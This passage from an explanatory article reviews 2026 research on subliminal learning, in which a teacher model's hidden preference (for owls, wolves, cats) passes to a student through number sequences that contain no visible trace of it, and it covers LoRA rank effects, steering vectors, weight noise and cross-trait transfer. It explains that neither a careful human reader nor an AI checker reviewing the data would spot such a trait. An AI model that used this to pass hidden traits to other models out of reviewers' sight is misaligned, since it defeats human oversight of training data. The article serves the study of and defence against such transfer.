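This is the main difference from the image experiments, where the signals were patterns in the photographs themselves. Networks with different designs could learn from the same altered photographs, and even people responded slightly to tiny alterations. Someone with enough samples of both could detect a statistical difference between these numbers and an ordinary model's. But nothing in the numbers alone links that difference to owls, so people are not overlooking a general pattern they could learn with more effort.

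A much simpler experiment shows the effect without language. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) study a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs that have no task. The teacher learns to recognise digits, but its extra outputs are not trained. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it becomes much better than chance at recognising digits. The extra outputs depend on the same inner layers as the digit outputs, so training one set also changes the other. In these experiments, the transfer required the teacher and student to start with identical weights.

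*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the calculation covers only the student's first step and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. The calculation also assumes that the student matches the teacher's full outputs, while most language-model experiments use only sampled text. In the standard cat experiment, the teacher's weights don't change, because its preference comes from an instruction.

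Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help fill this last gap in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity. Fine-tuning then gave the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activity as it wrote the training numbers, nearly all the transfer disappeared. Undoing the student's shift in that direction removed over half the acquired behaviour. In one model, preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and adding their vectors directly didn't produce those preferences either.

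### Is it an artefact of the training method?

Two papers from June 2026 raise doubts about how general the effect is in language models. Both concern LoRA, a cheap way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin grids of numbers, *r* is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α controls the size of the addition. For a 4,000 by 4,000 grid of weights, LoRA with rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

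Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak at very low ranks, strongest somewhere in the middle and weak again at high ones. These are some of their results for wolves, with the student keeping the same standing instructions in training and testing:

| Rank | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions, which for Qwen usually begin by identifying the model as Qwen. When the researchers fine-tuned students with a version that named ChatGPT instead, wolves appeared in up to 97.9% of answers under those instructions, but in less than 1% under Qwen's usual ones. The learned change acted mainly at the words that training and testing had in common. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" recovered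 most of the effect for cats and eagles.

Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA. It worked with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but failed under plain gradient descent. A few numbers in the LoRA grids had such large gradients that they dominated the plain updates. The calculation above assumes plain gradient descent. It can still be correct despite this failure, because it gives only the direction of a first step and doesn't show that the student will move far enough to change its answers.

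It seems fair to call the results of many of the animal experiments an artefact, but the word is too strong for subliminal learning as a whole. The digit experiment doesn't depend on LoRA, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes the models in which Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent results. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only open models.

Even the results from open models conflict. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe report that students of Llama 3.1 8B named the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe chose their training settings separately for each model, which may explain the difference.

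### Noise or meaning?

In August, Hadley and Gultepe addressed what links an animal to particular numbers. The link might come from meaning. For example, a model that loves cats could write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Or the link might come from accidental connections in the weights.

To find out, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. They expected the noise to weaken the transfer if the link depended on meaning. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections matter, though noise might also make a model's preferences easier to change by any means. The researchers could test that possibility by fine-tuning noisy and ordinary copies on text that openly praises cats.

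Hadley and Gultepe also disagree with Blank and colleagues about what students learn. In Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, students acquired a vector similar to the teacher's when the teacher had an added steering vector, but not when the teacher was given an instruction. For their comparison, they took the vector from the model's response to "Tell me about" an animal, while Blank and colleagues used the shift in activity that the instruction itself caused. An instruction to love cats may change a model's activity in ways that a question about cats doesn't.

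Meaning still affects which preferences change. In October, Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how data from a teacher with one trait changed the student's probability of naming each of 30 traits. For a teacher trait *z* and a possible answer *z′*, their measure is

transfer(z, z′) = average of log [P(z′) after training ÷ P(z′) before training]

A teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 tests with cities, animals and colours, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait came first in about a quarter of tests, compared with the one in 30 expected by chance. Transfer was consistently stronger between related traits, such as similar colours, than between unrelated ones.

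This counts against the strongest version of the noise account, in which similar instructions needn't produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong found that traits that shifted the number probabilities in similar ways also tended to transfer to each other, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.72 in one model. Both findings can be true because the link between green and a particular number may be an accident of the weights, but the model represents emerald and green similarly, so the same accident affects both.

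### What reading the data can and cannot reveal

Someone who reads a training set before a developer uses it can find insults, false statements and open praise of owls. But if the text is a list of numbers generated by a model that favors owls, even a careful reader would find nothing about owls. Tests by Cloud and colleagues suggest that a language model checking the data would miss the preference too.

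A reviewer therefore needs to know which model wrote the text, what instructions or training that model had, and whether it shares a base model with the one that will learn from it. This information is increasingly relevant because developers train many models on text written by other models. Reading the data is still useful for the examples behind emergent misalignment, because a reviewer can see the flawed code or false answers even if their broader effects are hard to predict.

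Developers can also test the model after training. Nief and colleagues' results imply that developers should test it under the same standing instructions that users will encounter, since a preference can be strong under one set of instructions and absent under another. Zhao and Zhong's results suggest testing for related traits as well, because a check for "emerald" alone could miss a larger shift towards green.

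Another option is to examine the data with the model that will learn from it. Before any fine-tuning, Hadley and Gultepe calculated how training on the data would push the model's internal activity. For teachers with an added steering vector, the average push correlated with that vector, so some of the signal was detectable in advance. They do not report the same success for teachers that had only received an instruction, which is the more common experiment. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models and harmless preferences, and nobody has established how often such transfer happens by accident in ordinary training.
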